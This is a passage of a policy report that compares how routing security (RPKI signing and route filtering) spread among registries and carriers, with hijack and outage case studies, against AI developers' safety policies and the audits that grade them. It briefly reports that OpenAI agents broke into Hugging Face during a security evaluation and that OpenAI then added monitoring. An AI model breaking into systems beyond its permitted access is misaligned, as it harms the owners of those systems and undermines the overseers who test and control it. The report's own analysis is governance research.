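The registry's own work better explains the early rise. IDNIC's signing system dates from November 2019 and was built into the portal that members already used (IDNIC, 2020). In a 2021 campaign, IDNIC emailed members to warn them that their announcements were insecure, put a badge on its website showing each visitor whether their address had a ROA, and added a button for fixing a missing or faulty one. By Lumintarjo's count, approaching members directly produced 3,641 ROAs, compared with 235 from social media and 42 from workshops. IDNIC (2024) also credits webinars, personal contact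 and targeted email. These are the campaigners' own figures, but their account fits the timing of the rise, which the exchange's policy does not.

There may have been a second jump. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) reports a rise from 66.03% to 90.55% within three months of 2025. But the registry had already reported 83% to 86% that February, far above the starting figure, so the two figures must measure different things. The reported rise came two years after the exchange began to refuse invalid routes, and in the year when IDNIC launched a drive for 100% coverage.

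APNIC argues that refusing invalid routes made sense once coverage had reached 89% or 90%, because by then refusing them rarely blocked a legitimate route. That can't have been the original reason if the policy dates from 2023, when coverage was about 76%. But APNIC's argument still suggests that in Indonesia widespread signing made refusal easier, rather than refusal leading to more signing.

### The large carriers start to filter

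Filtering spread among the large carriers one company at a time. AT&T began rejecting invalid routes from its peers in February 2019. Madory found that all but one of the carriers that buy no transit were rejecting invalid routes by April 2024. Donnini reports in *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* that Sparkle, the Italian carrier that sent SEACOM's traffic to the wrong network in the SingNet case, followed in February 2026.

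Invalid routes now barely spread. In September 2026, IPinfo found that a typical valid prefix was visible to 596 of the routers that feed the public collectors, while a typical invalid one was visible to two. Filtering is probably only part of the reason, because nearly half of the invalid routes reached only one of those routers, and some of these may be internal routes that would never have travelled far. Still, the difference is large and consistent with the decline that Madory had measured by 2024.

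Filtering by carriers doesn't get holders to sign, because carriers penalise a wrong record but not a missing one, as IIX does. In the same count, a typical unsigned prefix was visible to 595 routers, almost the same number as a valid one.

When carriers began to filter is easier to establish than why. Competition for traffic, which drove adoption in Gill and colleagues' model, is an unlikely motive because dropping a route attracts no customers. Lumintarjo's slides give the exchange's reasons for filtering. Without filtering, one member's typing error would spread to hundreds of routing tables at once, and members connect to exchange traffic, "not to debug routing errors". Large carriers are in much the same position. Filtering is also easier for carriers that start late, since earlier filterers have already pushed many address holders to correct their records.

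Public pressure may have contributed. In April 2020 the Internet company Cloudflare launched a website called "Is BGP Safe Yet?", which lists the major networks that filter and those that don't, and lets visitors test their own provider. The site clearly had some influence, since the Chinese deployment guide sends users there to check. But AT&T had started filtering more than a year before the site launched, and Sparkle didn't start until almost six years after. Many carriers started in between, but signing also rose in those years, and carriers could see their rivals filtering without disaster. The site's effect on adoption is hard to isolate because any large carrier could be listed, which leaves no unlisted group for comparison.

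Customers may also be starting to care about secure routing. Donnini reports that corporate security teams now ask how much of their traffic runs over signed routes and how much would break if more providers filtered. This would weaken Huston's argument that hardly any customers know what secure routing is. However, Donnini markets IPinfo's routing data to those teams.

### Legal terms in North America

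ARIN, the North American registry, had contracts that discouraged both signing and filtering. Its technology was much like that of its European counterpart, the RIPE NCC, but the Internet Governance Project found in 2017 that European address holders had signed far more prefixes, and attributed much of the difference to legal terms.

The first obstacle for address holders was eligibility. ARIN would certify only addresses that it had issued itself and that were under contract. Many of the oldest American blocks were issued before ARIN existed, and some of their holders feared that signing a contract would weaken their claim to the addresses. To reassure such holders, RIPE adopted policies between 2012 and 2016 that opened certification to non-members and holders of old blocks, and set out when it could revoke a certificate. ARIN's members tried to pass a similar policy for old blocks and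 failed.

The second obstacle was an indemnity clause, in which users of the service agreed to protect ARIN from any resulting claims. Operators told the Internet Governance Project that the clause put too much risk on them.

ARIN's terms also hindered networks that wanted to filter. Validating software needs a registry's public key to check that registry's records, and RIPE's software came with the keys of every registry except ARIN. To get ARIN's key, an operator had to visit ARIN's website and accept an agreement with another indemnity clause. Without the key, the software would classify every route signed only in North America as "not found". This made signing less valuable even to address holders who were happy with their own contract. One large operator called the restriction a "showstopper for global RPKI deployment".

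ARIN reasonably pointed out that carriers put similar clauses in their own contracts, and that a network that filters routes using the registry's data can damage its main business if something goes wrong. The objectors wanted ARIN to offer the data anonymously or without a warranty, as it already did with its public directory of address holders. In 2019 the legal scholars Christopher Yoo and David Wishnick investigated the complaints and also recommended easing the terms.

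ARIN has since relaxed its legal terms, and validating software now generally includes its key. The region's signing rate was 52.5% in February 2026, up about 10 percentage points in a year, according to Hermoso's *Asia Pacific RPKI Update*. That is still below the 74.1% in RIPE's region, but APNIC's tests now find more filtering in North America than in any other region, so the legal terms evidently did no lasting damage to filtering there.

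These figures don't show how much the easing contributed, because the largest carriers began to filter in the same years. Other obstacles remain. Wolff (2024), in *Why is Routing Security Adoption Moving So Slowly?*, found that signing varied with a network's region, size, type of organisation and the complexity of its address holdings. Small networks lack staff for the extra work, while large ones may have passed address blocks to customers who pass them on again. In ARIN's region, usually only the original holder can sign for such a block, so a customer that wants a ROA has to persuade its provider.

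### A US proposal loses its legal footing

On 6 June 2024, all five members of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, voted to propose rules on routing security. The FCC (2024) wanted every broadband provider to write a confidential plan for signing and filtering and update it each year. The nine largest, including AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, would file their plans and also publish progress data every quarter. Smaller providers would only have to show their plans on request.

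The proposal in the FCC's *Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress; Secure Internet Routing* (2024) set no industry-wide requirements or deadlines for signing or filtering. A provider that had done very little could have complied by reporting its progress and its plans, although the FCC meant to judge whether the plans were reasonable.

The FCC based the proposal "primarily" on Title II of the Communications Act, which covers common carriers such as telephone companies. Title II applied only if broadband counted as a common-carrier service, as the FCC had decided in April 2024. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it doesn't and struck down the April decision. The proposal lost its main legal basis before the FCC had adopted a final rule. The case was about net neutrality, so the court didn't consider whether another law could support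 the routing plans.

The episode therefore shows that a mandate can fail in court, but not whether this one would have worked. North American signing rose by about 10 points in the year after the ruling, so holders didn't need the rule to sign. Some may have signed because they expected eventual regulation, but the figures don't separate them from the rest.

The US government needed no new authority to sign its own addresses, yet it lagged far behind the companies it wanted to regulate. By the FCC's figures, valid ROAs covered 36% of traffic from other American networks and less than 1% from federal ones. *The US Makes a Big Step Toward Better Routing Security* (Polk 2024) reports that the Department of Commerce began to sign in May 2024, although registries had been issuing certificates since 2011. Wolff notes that government and university networks know less about RPKI than Internet companies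 do, and have less incentive to adopt it.

Polk suggests that the government should also refuse to buy network services from providers with poor routing security. The government would be acting as a customer, so the rule wouldn't depend on how the law classifies broadband. It would also give providers a large buyer that cares about routing security, which they have mostly lacked.

### A voluntary code

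The Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) is a voluntary code for networks and exchange points. Members promise to filter bad announcements, keep their contact details current and publish their routes so others can check them. Takeuchi values it as the closest thing Indonesia's exchange points have to a shared rulebook, but finds that they still use different software, filters and policies.

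*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) found that members were more likely than other networks to follow the practices in the code, although not all of them met every requirement. Joining may not have caused this difference. A network that already filters can join with almost no extra work and gain some good publicity, while a careless one would have to change first. A better test would follow the same networks from before they joined until some years afterwards.

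Kentik notes that China Telecom was involved in several major route leaks between 2010 and 2019, and joined the MANRS routing security code in late 2020. No major leak has involved a Chinese carrier since. Kentik takes this as a sign that the earlier leaks came from poor safeguards and not from malice. Joining the code may have helped, but major leaks were already rare, and other carriers were improving their own filters over the same period.

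Membership made almost no visible difference to signing. China Telecom's main network had four entries in CNNIC's records on 1 April 2026, more than five years after it joined. By 20 July it had 2,768. The code also accepts entries in the older databases, so China Telecom may not have broken its promise. But it signed only when its registry organised the work and its competitors were signing too.

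### Which levers have the best evidence

The five levers rank as follows by how well these cases support them, which is not the same as how powerful they are.

1. Defaults come first, if the word includes a registry doing most of the work for the holder. In both China and Indonesia, signing jumped after the registry had made it easy and then either published the records itself or contacted members one by one. The missing ARIN key shows the same effect in reverse. All the clear successes, though, are in signing. Nobody has yet filtered on behalf of thousands of networks in the same way, except by being their provider.
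2. A chokepoint that refuses is well supported as a way to stop bad routes and get faulty records fixed. It has little support as a way to make others sign, because both the carriers and IIX let unsigned routes through. A chokepoint that refused unsigned routes might well force signing, but it would cut off about a third of the Internet's routes today.
3. A voluntary code has one proper comparison in its favour, and self-selection could explain much of the result.
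4. Public listing coincided with a period of rapid adoption among carriers, with no comparison group and several competing explanations. Indonesia's badges were part of a successful campaign, but nobody measured their separate effect.
5. A mandate comes last because the American one never got far enough to test.

Whether defaults or mandates rank higher depends on why China's carriers signed their routes. If the state told them to, the largest jump on record is evidence for mandates at least as much as for defaults. Even then, an order to three state-owned companies would be a poor guide to what a regulator could achieve with thousands of private ones.

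## Reports of attacks and outages under partial protection

Signing and filtering have now spread far enough that accidental hijacks of signed addresses do less damage than they used to. Deliberate attackers can still use false routes that pass validation. A wrong ROA can now take its own holder offline, because so many networks reject routes that conflict with it.

### The same accident before and after signing

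On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing 208.65.153.0/24, a quarter of a block that YouTube announced as a /22. Its provider, PCCW Global, passed the route on to the rest of the world. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* puts the start at 18:47 UTC and shows the false route at its widest spread two minutes later. YouTube responded after about 80 minutes by announcing the same /24, which won back part of the traffic. It then announced two /25s, which few networks accepted because they were so small. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the route.

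If YouTube had signed its /22 and PCCW had rejected invalid routes, the /24 announcement would have spread no further than PCCW. Neither company could do this in 2008 because the registries had not yet begun issuing certificates.

Governments still order such blocks, and carriers still leak them. On 16 June 2026 India blocked the messaging app Telegram to curb exam fraud, and the carrier Rcom began announcing Telegram's addresses. Telegram had signed all its routes. *When Local Blocks Go Global* (Madory, 2026) found that the false route to one of Telegram's address ranges reached only 1.6% of Kentik's vantage points. Rcom's only transit provider and two other Indian networks let the routes through, but most international carriers dropped them. A small part of Telegram's worldwide traffic still went to Rcom and was lost.

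The 1.6% figure probably makes filtering look slightly more effective than it was. Rcom announced the same /22 as Telegram rather than a smaller block inside it, so the two routes would have split the traffic even if no network had filtered.

Twitter's experience makes a better comparison, because the company signed all its routes between two similar accidents. In February 2021 a provider in Myanmar leaked a route meant to block Twitter, which disrupted the service around the region. When a Russian network leaked a similar route a year later, Twitter's ROAs greatly limited the damage, according to Madory. Leaks from Iraq in 2023 and later from Brazil also did little harm, though Madory concedes that in the Iraqi case nobody can be sure origin validation was the reason.

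### A signed address that carriers still misrouted

Cloudflare runs a popular domain name lookup service at the address 1.1.1.1. On 27 June 2024 at 18:51 UTC, the Brazilian network Eletronet announced 1.1.1.1/32, a block containing only that address. Cloudflare had signed the surrounding /24 with a maximum length of 24, so the announcement was invalid. Several networks still accepted it, although it was also far more specific than networks normally allow.

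According to Cloudflare's own report, *Cloudflare 1.1.1.1 incident on June 27, 2024* by Herdes, Zhang and Ryan, over 300 networks in 70 countries lost contact with the service. Few users were affected, under 1% in Britain and Germany. Cloudflare took 72 minutes to notice, and the hijack seemed to be over by 22:16.

Much of the damage came from one Tier 1 carrier, which accepted the route through its blackhole service. Such a service lets a customer under attack ask its provider to discard all traffic to an address. Providers check these requests loosely, so a carrier can filter its ordinary routes and still let in a hijack this way. Herdes and colleagues don't think ROAs can fix this, because Cloudflare would need thousands of extra records for single addresses, and each would let a forger announce that address under Cloudflare's network number and pass the check. They suggest a separate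 signed record of who may request a blackhole, but the draft standard for one has expired.

A second Brazilian network leaked the genuine /24 at the same time, which slowed or blocked more traffic until 02:28 the next morning. Origin validation classed the leaked route as valid because its origin was Cloudflare. ASPA would have detected the leak if Eletronet had published a list of its providers and the carrier that received the route had checked it against that list.

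### Attacks that pass the check

On 17 August 2022 an attacker stole about $235,000 from 32 users of Celer Bridge, a service for moving money between cryptocurrencies. The thefts took place over about three hours, and one user lost $156,000. These figures come from *Celer Bridge incident analysis* by Kacherginsky, an analyst at the exchange Coinbase, which was not a target.

Celer ran part of its service on Amazon's network. The attacker announced a /24 inside an Amazon /11, with a forged path that ended in one of Amazon's own AS numbers. Amazon had signed a ROA covering the block, and Arelion, the large carrier through which the route spread, rejected invalid routes. But the ROA let three Amazon networks announce anything from a /10 down to a /24, so the false route passed validation. Madory explains in *What can be learned from recent BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* that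 a ROA for exactly the /11 would have made the /24 invalid. The attacker would then have had to announce the whole /11 and compete with Amazon's own route.

More filtering would not have helped here. A forged origin can also mislead the people watching for hijacks. Madory notes that a monitoring system might have mistaken the new /24 for one of Amazon's own. Amazon did not announce the /24 until an hour after the last hijack ended.

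Encryption did not protect Celer's users either. The attacker had a valid certificate for the hijacked site within about three minutes of the hijack. Companies that issue certificates commonly check an applicant by contacting the site over the Internet, so whoever controls the route can pass the check. Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, from September 2026, describes the same weakness at the software company Softaculous, where a hijacker obtained a certificate and sent some customers a malicious update. These cases show that a hijacker can get the certificates TLS relies on, which weakens Huston's argument that application providers gain little from secure routing because TLS already protects them.

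Attackers can also change method during a campaign. The hijacks of Chinese address blocks that began in June 2026 used false origins at first. From 19 July, according to BGPKIT, the attackers kept the real origins and inserted a network of their own into the paths, upstream of the real carriers. Origin validation can't detect this. One snapshot showed 1,294 China Mobile prefixes with such paths, and the last sightings were on 14 October. The switch came just after the Chinese registry's mass signing, and Furuness and colleagues' simulations had suggested that attackers would adapt in roughly this way, but nobody knows why these attackers switched.

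In July 2025 an attacker posed as a small Indonesian Internet provider, using forged documents and a lookalike domain name, and persuaded staff at a multinational carrier to connect the attacker's network. The attacker then announced addresses belonging to LACNIC, the Latin American registry, in three bursts of about 20, 15 and 5 minutes. LACNIC first heard of the problem from a user whose emails never arrived. The real Indonesian provider came under suspicion until investigators found that it was also a victim.

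Staff of the Asia-Pacific and Latin American registries presented the case at the APRICOT 2026 conference. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) says the attacker "did not bypass RPKI" and blames the carrier's identity checks. The RPKI didn't cause the harm, and more filtering would probably have reduced it, though some ROAs with generous maximum lengths let false announcements of smaller blocks pass as valid. ASPA would have made the attack much harder, because the Indonesian provider could have published a list of its real providers, which would not have included the multinational carrier.

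### Outages that start in the records

Wider filtering increases both the protection from correct ROAs and the damage from wrong ones. Suppose a share p of networks is behind filters. A hijack of a smaller block inside a signed prefix then reaches roughly 1 − p of all networks. A ROA that wrongly makes the holder's own route invalid cuts the holder off from roughly p of all networks, unless a wider valid route covers the same addresses. Raising p from 10% to 80% reduces the hijack's reach from about 90% of networks to 20%, but increases the share cut off by the bad record from about 10% to 80%. Real networks don't follow these proportions exactly, but two outages show the same trade-off.

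The first incident hit Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator, on 3 January 2024. An attacker logged in to its account at the European registry with a weak password from a public leak and started editing its ROAs. The edits did little damage for some hours, but at about 14:20 UTC the attacker published ROAs that assigned two of Orange's /12 blocks to an unrelated network. Over a thousand genuine routes became invalid, and carriers that filtered invalid routes stopped carrying them. *Digging into the Orange España Hack* by Madory shows the number of Orange routes in global circulation falling from about 9,200 to 7,400. Traffic began to recover just before 18:00, when Orange had regained the account.

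Madory argues that the RPKI no more caused the outage than a router would if somebody stole its password and switched it off. That is fair as to blame, but a thief with a router's password can disable only that router. The thief at Orange used false ROAs to get carriers around the world to drop Orange's routes, which worked only because those carriers were filtering.

Staying out of the RPKI would not have protected Orange, because the attacker needed only the login to its account, which had apparently never been used to create a ROA before that day. The registry had not required two-factor login, and afterwards it urged all its members to turn it on.

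The North Korean outage that began on 18 March 2025 was probably accidental. At 09:30 UTC, the country's first ROA appeared, with a maximum prefix length of 22. North Korea's only Internet provider announces four /24s, which exceed that length, so all four became invalid. Carriers began to drop them six minutes later. The outage lasted more than 16 hours, until new ROAs made the routes valid.

Unlike most holders of invalid prefixes, North Korea had no broader route that filtering networks would accept. It stayed partly reachable because some carriers didn't filter. In *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA*, Madory traces the route through China and finds that Arelion, GTT, Verizon and Cogent dropped it, while three other carriers never did. One of the three was the international network of the Orange group, whose Spanish branch had been disrupted by other carriers' filters the year before. If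 those three had also filtered, far fewer networks could have reached North Korea.

A missing record does much less harm than a wrong one. If a registry accidentally deleted all its ROAs, routes would become "not found" and networks would keep accepting them. In a comment on APNIC's article, Snijders explains this is deliberate, because the system should "fail open". Address holders would lose their protection against hijacks, but their traffic would still arrive.

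### Flaws in the standards and the software

Most known weaknesses in validators appear to be of this milder kind. If a validator stops working, the routers that rely on it eventually fall back on ordinary BGP.

For *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by feeding some 20 million deliberately altered records to the three main validators and checking where the programs disagreed. They found 61 kinds of disagreement and traced 23 to the RPKI standards, which run to about 50 documents. They also found two flaws that could crash a validator, and reported both to the developers. After adding problems from earlier research, bug reports and their own survey of live servers, they identified 12 faults in the standards, eight of them new. They also traced 24 of 52 previously known vulnerabilities to the standards.

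Jacobsen and colleagues count any difference in results as a security weakness, even if nobody has shown how to exploit it, so the 61 disagreements are not 61 known ways to attack the Internet. Still, some faults have had real effects. Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner (2024) report in *RPKI* that Amazon's certificates contained an optional field that the standards didn't clearly allow or forbid. One validator, Fort, rejected the certificates, which left more than 6,000 Amazon prefixes unprotected in every network that relied on Fort.

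The damage was limited because Fort accounts for only about 5% of validators in use. Routinator accounts for 72%, so the same fault in it would have removed protection from most networks that filter. In *Pruning the Tree*, Schulmann and Vogel (2025) blame the complexity of the RPKI for both the flaws and the small number of validators. They propose a simpler design that would have prevented at least ten known vulnerabilities.

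The harm from a software failure also grows with adoption. Most protected networks rely entirely on filters that other networks run. If a large carrier's validator fails, its customers also lose protection that they may not have known they had.

### Why nobody can count the hijacks prevented

Incidents that get written up tend to involve stolen money, a famous address or a whole country, so they are not a random sample. A ten-minute hijack of an obscure business may never be reported. Madory wrote five of the analyses used here, all for a company that sells network monitoring.

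Reports of damage also depend on who is reporting. Orange said on social media that the incident "only affected the navigation of some services" (quoted in The Record), while Madory describes a national outage. APNIC's *When routing breaks your (open) DNS service* (2024) says Cloudflare's incident may have affected millions of users but was probably marginal for the Internet as a whole. The RIPE NCC says its data on the YouTube incident cannot show how many sites lost access. APNIC's article on the 2025 attack says both that the false routes reached a small part of the Internet and that they spread widely.

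Even the reported cause of an outage can be wrong at first. When 1.1.1.1 failed again in July 2025, an Indian carrier was hijacking the address, and the hijack looked like the obvious cause. Bhatia (2025) later updated *Cloudflare DNS outage & BGP route hijack* to say that Cloudflare's own account had ruled out the hijack as the cause.

Prevented hijacks are even harder to study, since a filter that works leaves nothing for users to notice. The usual substitute is to measure how far invalid routes spread. In July 2026 Kentik reported that they rarely reach more than a third of the Internet. This is good evidence that filtering would contain a typical accident, but it can't be used to calculate how many attacks were stopped. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) classed over 91% of invalid results as harmless, so a count of rejected routes would consist mostly of record-keeping errors. It would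 also leave out any attacker who saw a ROA and didn't try.

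## Audits of what AI developers and deployers have adopted

By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had promised to publish a safety policy for their most capable AI models had done so. That 60% is close to the share of Internet routes that had a valid ROA at the time. Like a ROA, a safety policy protects people only if somebody acts on it. Most audits of AI companies grade documents, because outsiders can easily count policies but can rarely check whether a company follows them.

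### Who has published a safety policy

In a frontier safety policy, a company sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories also pledged to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce.

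METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the 12 companies that had such a policy in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. IBM, Samsung, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul but aren't on the list. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them risks only its reputation.

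METR read the 12 policies and recorded which of nine elements each contains.

| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's parameters against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
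| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The least common elements are those that would make a company stop, or show that it should. According to METR's lists, only six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This count is generous, because METR recorded whether an element was present and didn't grade its strength.

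### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies in more depth. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas closest to their expertise, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the overall result and the grades for two of the areas.

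| Company | Published policy | Grade for policy | Grade for current harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D- | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | C- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F | F |

The grade for current harms comes closest to measuring results, because it includes the models' scores on four sets of safety benchmarks. It roughly agrees with the grade for policy for the top three companies, but not for lower-ranked ones. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no policy but did better on current harms than Meta and xAI, which have one.

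This means that a customer can't treat a published policy as a sign of a safe product. It doesn't prove that the policies fail at their own purpose, because the reviewers also took incidents into account. They marked Meta down over child safety and xAI over sexual images of minors, and a policy on catastrophic risks isn't mainly meant to prevent either problem.

Most of the other evidence is what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it is hard to tell whether a company that discloses little is also doing little. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. For the first time, xAI didn't answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, though the reviewers also found serious gaps in its testing.

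The panel isn't neutral about the subject. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several members are known for their concern about advanced AI, and that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action. A panel of sceptics might have given higher grades for the same evidence. Its factual findings depend less on the members' views, and several concern whether anyone checks a model properly before people use it:

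- None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause serious harm.
- Almost none had obtained an independent review of its own safety tests.
- OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it had completed that testing only after a period of broad internal use.

These gaps may be in disclosure rather than in practice, since a company could have run a trial and kept it secret. But companies usually publicise good safety work, so the absence of any such report is fairly strong evidence that little of it happens.

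### Grades for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model, from its training data to its effects after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall in the average score partly reflects changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Adding secretive companies lowers the average even if no company becomes more secretive. Companies' willingness to take part also matters. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including IBM, submitted their own reports,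 while the researchers had to prepare the other six.

The counts also agree so little that IBM could rank near the top or near the bottom for adoption, depending on which document is checked. IBM has the highest transparency score and signed the Seoul commitments, but it isn't on METR's list. It may be missing because it doesn't train frontier models and so has less to write a frontier policy about.

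The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* tracks how 13 organisations document their models' effects on society. It found uneven progress, and warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead companies to disclose information privately. A regulator may learn more from a private report than from a public one, but other companies and researchers learn nothing from it, so outsiders may soon have less information for measuring adoption.

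### Deployers are mostly outside the audits

All these audits sample companies that train models. Many more companies build products on somebody else's model, and the grades are poor evidence of what those deployers do.

A deployer that uses a developer's hosted model gets the developer's classifiers and account checks without doing anything itself, much as a small network benefits when its provider filters. A deployer that runs an open-weight model has only the protection built into the model, which it can alter, and whatever it adds. Mistral defended this arrangement to Axios, saying that the index penalises open models and that businesses can build in the controls their own context requires. Businesses can add such controls, but Mistral's statement doesn't include any figures on how many of its customers have. A developer's grade, whether low like Mistral's or high, therefore doesn't prove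 whether the products built on its model are safe.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have policies that explicitly take their rivals' behaviour into account. They do this in different ways, which affects how one company's decision would spread to the others.

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. When OpenAI announced it, the company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly admitted that it was making an adjustment, judged that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

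Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. The institute's reviewers later argued that such clauses encourage a collective race to the bottom. The fourth condition partly addresses this concern. If OpenAI always keeps stronger safeguards than its least careful rival, two companies with the same clause can't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each has to stay above the other. But a single careless company without such a clause could lower the standard for every company that has one, almost to its own level. The condition also depends on OpenAI judging its own safeguards correctly, since the clause doesn't require an outsider to confirm that judgement.

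The framework's text may soon change. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest level of danger in cybersecurity as a second reason for tighter safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, and still referred readers to the 2025 framework. The clause allows OpenAI to loosen its rules because of a rival, but OpenAI's own accident and its model's abilities prompted this revision.

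The 17 April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the safety of frontier models as a global public good. It says the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". This is the critical mass problem from the economic models rather than free riding.

The practical effect is in the framework's later rules for deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, Google may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, the additional risk from Google's own release is probably low under the framework.

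Suppose three developers have equally capable models, none of them well guarded. Each can correctly conclude that its own release adds little danger, since a criminal could use either of the others. If all three models were well guarded, each developer could correctly conclude that dropping its safeguards would add a lot of danger. Both situations are self-sustaining, and this reasoning offers no way to get from the first to the second.

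DeepMind doesn't apply this reasoning everywhere. For models that might speed up AI research or act against their developers' wishes, the framework doesn't mention rivals' models as a factor in judging deployment safeguards. That makes sense, because a company benefits from controlling its own systems whatever others do. But when protecting the parameters against theft, DeepMind can accept a level of security that matches what others apply to similar models.

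*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, concluded that the update improved the framework overall but still left too much to internal judgement, with little external accountability. This matters most for the clause on misuse, because the risk a release adds depends on an estimate of what criminals would do without it, and the company that wants to release makes that estimate itself.

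According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced the last of these versions in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), updated in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first list includes keeping up its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, such as classifiers and controls on who may bypass them. Of the second list, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does make three promises that depend on competitors:

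1. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay if necessary.
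3. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These promises work in the opposite direction from OpenAI's clause, because a rival's good behaviour raises Anthropic's obligations. The second promise has the most demanding condition. It resembles the vote that Avramopoulos proposed for secure routing, in which a yes binds only if everyone votes yes, and it too can be blocked by a single holdout. If each of five competitors independently has a 90% chance of being demonstrably safe, the chance that all five are is only 59%. Because Anthropic also needs strong evidence, one secretive company is enough to keep the promise from applying. The third promise is more likely to matter in practice because it requires only one good example. It is the closest thing in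 these policies to a carrier copying a rival that has started to filter.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if a careful company stops alone, it lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. It concedes that this has not happened yet. An Anthropic executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

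Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had broken the expectation that its policy was binding. In the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change argued that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others didn't adopt similar ones. The insider accepted that people could easily have taken the commitments as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied that employees had explicitly described the policy as binding more than a dozen times. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe the company broke its word, and that some now trust no laboratory's safety commitments.

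GovAI worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse, but preferred an honest policy to a pledge that Anthropic wouldn't keep. Both points are sound. A promise that a company will drop under pressure gives its rivals false reassurance, and the race models depend heavily on what each developer believes about the others. But the more honest policy also removed the strongest example anyone could point to of a company promising to stop on its own.

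The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. All four are among the six companies whose policies contained every element on METR's list. The institute also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None of them has defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it was over.

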